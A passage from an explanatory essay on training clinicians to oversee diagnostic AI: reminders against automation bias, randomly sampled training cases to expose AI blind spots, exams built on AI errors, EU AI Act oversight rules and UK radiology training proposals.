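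But the physicians with reminders also changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, and agreed more with the AI. Some of their gain may therefore come from accepting good advice rather than resisting bad advice. That can't fully explain the gain, since the group with shared responsibility also changed more diagnoses and ended up less accurate. Liu and Wu don't report separate results for the cases where the AI was wrong, which we would need to find out what happened.

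The confidence result is also less impressive than it looks. The gap of 0.04 is probably between each physician's average confidence and their average accuracy, because a gap that small on single answers would mean physicians were almost certain of every correct diagnosis and had almost no confidence in every wrong one. A physician can have a small gap between the two averages without knowing which diagnoses to recheck.

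The reminder appeared only when the physician and the AI disagreed. Physicians who agreed with the AI went straight to the next case, so an overseer who shared the AI's blind spot would see no reminder when they most needed one. Liu and Wu also warn that the effect may fade as people get used to the reminders.

### Cases drawn at random

The most direct way to fill the gaps in AI-selected material is to add cases that no AI selected. A hospital could draw some of each resident's X-rays at random from all its patients and have somebody label them without the AI. If a blind spot makes up a share f of all cases, the chance that n random cases include at least one from it is

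1 − (1 − f)^n

If a blind spot makes up 1% of cases, a random sample of 100 cases has a 63% chance of including at least one example of it, and a sample of 299 has a 95% chance. One example is seldom enough to learn from, so the table also shows how many cases a resident needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least five.

| Blind spot's share of all cases | Random cases needed to see at least one | Random cases needed to see at least five |
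|---|---|---|
| 4% | 74 | about 230 |
| 1% | 299 | about 910 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 9,150 |

The random cases can be a small part of the training. If they make up a fifth of what a resident reads, 300 of the first 1,500 X-rays will be random. They also give the resident a fair idea of how common each condition is. For a blind spot as rare as one case in 1,000, random sampling is too slow, and someone has to look for examples deliberately.

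Labeling the X-rays is the main expense. A hospital can't just use X-rays from patients who also had a CT scan, because doctors order scans when they suspect something, so the sample would leave out small collapsed lungs that nobody suspected. Scanning 300 random patients would be expensive and expose many healthy people to radiation. Several experts could instead label the X-rays without seeing the AI's output, though they might also miss some of the small collapsed lungs.

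Giving every resident the same 300 cases could save hospitals money, but there is a 5% risk that the sample would contain nothing from the blind spot, leaving all the residents with the same gap. With separate samples, at least one of ten residents would almost certainly see an example and could show it to the others. Drawing each resident's cases from a larger shared pool would give some of that protection for less money.

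The evidence for this measure is indirect, because the studies of varied practice with rocks and aircraft faults didn't include an AI's blind spot. A trial would have to show how many random cases it takes to change what an overseer notices.

Randomly drawn cases can also uncover blind spots that nobody knew about. Suppose an AI is wrong on 5% of X-rays and always misses a condition found in 1% of them. Among 300 random cases, it will make about 15 errors, and about three of those will be missed cases of that condition. An expert who reviews the errors may spot the pattern. The hospital can then search its records for more examples and use them in training.

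### Letting several models choose the cases

A hospital could also have several AI models pick the training cases, so that each finds some cases the others miss. Suppose three models each recognise 20% of the atypical cases of a disease. If their successes were unrelated, together they would recognise about 49% of those cases. If they all recognised the same ones, the total would still be only 20%. Because models tend to share errors, the real figure would probably be in between.

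The models may be more useful for finding cases that experts should label. When one model labels an X-ray normal and another labels it abnormal, at least one is wrong, and an expert can decide which. This costs much less than having experts label everything. A small, weak model might be better to pair with a leading model than another leading model, because its errors overlap less, though the experts would have more false alarms to sort through. The file would still need some random cases to cover the errors that all the models share.

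### Exams on cases the AI gets wrong

Once a blind spot is known, an exam can test whether overseers share it. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the final exam for British radiologists could include AI-assisted X-ray reporting in which the AI is sometimes wrong. Candidates would need to know the AI's weaknesses and have the confidence to overrule it.

The overseers' exam needs a separate pass mark for cases the AI got wrong. If these make up 10 of 100 cases and the overall pass mark is 85%, a candidate who misses all ten can still pass with 90%. The exam also has to include correct AI answers that look doubtful.

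A handful of cases isn't enough to test a candidate. If passing requires catching 80% of the AI's errors, a candidate who usually catches half of them has a 19% chance of passing with five cases and a 0.6% chance with 20. A candidate who usually catches 90% would pass the 20-case exam about 96% of the time. Candidates should also complete part of the exam without the AI, to separate inherited errors from automation bias.

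Examiners can deliberately include only the blind spots they know about. If an unknown blind spot affects 1% of cases, an exam with 100 random X-rays would contain one example on average and none 37% of the time. Judging by the spacecraft experiments, how well candidates catch known errors may also be a poor guide to how well they catch other kinds. The exam needs new cases after every major update to the AI and whenever candidates have had time to learn the old ones, as baggage screeners did with their test images.

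### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires trained overseers, but its rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that develop such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names.

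Article 26 covers deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (quoted in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*) and give those people the support they need.

Lawmakers postponed both articles in July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

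The same amendments weakened a broader training duty. The Act's rules on AI literacy have applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. They originally required companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) only requires companies to take measures to support its development. Lawmakers said the stricter duty didn't suit every company and particularly burdened small ones.

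Neither Article 14 nor the training duty in Article 26 specifies where an overseer's practice cases should come from, so a company could apparently train its overseers entirely on material that the AI selected and labelled. Article 14 does give regulators some basis to object, because an overseer who has never heard of a system's known blind spot hardly understands its limits.

For remote biometric identification, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. A second person helps guard against carelessness, but two people who learned to compare faces from the same AI-selected photographs may both accept the same false match. The article doesn't require them to have trained on different material.

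*TechDispatch on human oversight* (2025) similarly recommends that organisations give operators adequate training and support, and choose people with the necessary expertise.

### AI-free practice in British radiology

Radiologists in the United Kingdom have made more specific proposals. Critical appraisal of AI has been an expected skill in their training curriculum since 2021, but Agarwal and colleagues report that no postgraduate medical exam tests it. Agarwal and colleagues, mostly trainees and fellows themselves, also worry that AI may change which X-rays trainees see. If software sends abnormal X-rays to senior staff first and one day reports the clearly normal ones alone, trainees will learn from the remaining X-rays.

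One proposal is to reserve some X-rays for trainees to report without AI. Another is to keep AI out of the local test that junior radiologists take before they can issue provisional reports at night. By the final exam, candidates could use an AI that sometimes makes mistakes. This order makes sense because trainees would build their own skill before they had to judge when the AI is wrong. The experiments with coloured squares suggest that training without AI wouldn't be enough unless the stage with a fallible AI followed it.

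Agarwal and colleagues also see a case for using AI early. With software as a second reader, trainees could start night duty sooner, which would relieve senior colleagues and give the trainees experience with urgent cases. But they may not see enough cases without its influence to learn to read scans independently. They would also have to catch the software's mistakes. In one UK study, a program that looks for signs of stroke on CT scans had an error rate of 9%.

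Having people read some X-rays without AI raises an ethical problem because those patients lose any benefit the AI would have given them. A third proposal largely avoids this by having the AI read every X-ray but showing its findings only to fully qualified radiologists, so the resident has to write a report without them. The supervising radiologist can then compare the report with the AI's findings before signing. Hospitals would need software that can hide the AI's findings from some users, and supervisors with enough time to look at the X-ray themselves when the resident and the AI agree.
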